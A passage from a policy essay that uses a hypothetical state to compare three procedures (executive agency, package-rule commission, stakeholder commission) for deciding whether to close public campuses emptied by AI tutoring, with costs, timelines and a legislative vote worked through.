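Almost all of these proposals concern workers, and few address institutions. A token tax might pay a laid-off lecturer to retrain, but it would not determine whether the college should close or replace its library. The national unemployment rate is also a poor trigger for helping a town, because a closure that put 2,000 people out of work would raise the US rate by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

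### A hypothetical state with 12 campuses

In a hypothetical state with 12 public campuses, AI tutoring has cut enrollment at four of them from 5,000 students each to 1,500. Each of the four employs 400 people and loses $20 million a year. A trial has found that AI tutoring works as well as the campuses' lecture courses. But one of the four also trains most of the region's nurses on hospital wards, and the trial did not cover that training.

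The state could use any of the three historical procedures. The times below are assumptions, counted from the day a law gives someone the job.

| | Executive agency | Commission with a package rule | Stakeholder commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard before the decision | Campus managers, possible buyers and AI suppliers | Anyone who attends a hearing at a listed campus | Groups with a seat |
| Who can block closures | The governor | The governor, or the legislature by rejecting the whole list | Any large bloc of members, then the legislature |
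| Time to a final decision | 4 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Where distrust is most likely | Staff and residents in all four towns | Towns that lose, and any that the commission lists and then spares | People without a seat, and members whose terms the legislature changes |

An executive agency would probably start with enrollment and costs. All four campuses look alike on those figures, so the agency could close the nursing program without realizing what the region would lose. If it also signed a private contract with a tutoring company, residents could not tell whether the company's interests had influenced the choice.

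Under a package rule, the state would publish its criteria, propose a list and have an auditor check the figures. Commissioners would then hold hearings at each campus, where hospital managers could explain the need for nurses, and the commission could take that campus off the list. But members of Congress accepted the rule before they knew for certain which bases would close, whereas everyone in this state can already see which campuses are nearly empty.

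Suppose the legislature has 60 districts and each closure costs its district $15 million. Closing all four campuses saves $80 million in the first year, or about $1.3 million per district. The list passes easily because 56 districts gain, while the other four each lose about $13.7 million on balance. Those four could fairly complain that the majority adopted the rule knowing who would pay. A law passed before AI tutoring had emptied any campus would be easier to defend.

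A stakeholder commission would give seats to the faculty union, students, employers and the four towns. It might close two campuses, turn a third into a nursing school and keep the last open with fewer staff. That could be a better plan than closing all four, or it could just be what it took to get everyone to agree. The legislature could then keep the closures and cut the money for the towns, much as Germany's government kept the terms it liked.

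The four campuses together lose about $6.7 million a month, so a slower decision costs more. The package commission would take eight months longer than the agency, at a cost of about $53 million, and the stakeholder commission would take 18 months longer, at a cost of about $120 million. The state could save some of this by having the campuses share administrators in the meantime. Halting admissions would save more, but it would empty the campuses before anyone had been heard.

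The 14,000 missing students could easily be left out of all three procedures. Many may prefer AI tutoring because it is cheap and they can study at home, but hearings mostly attract people who expect to lose something. If the tutoring company doubles its price after the campuses close, those students will be worse off too, and by then the state may have no lecturers to offer them.
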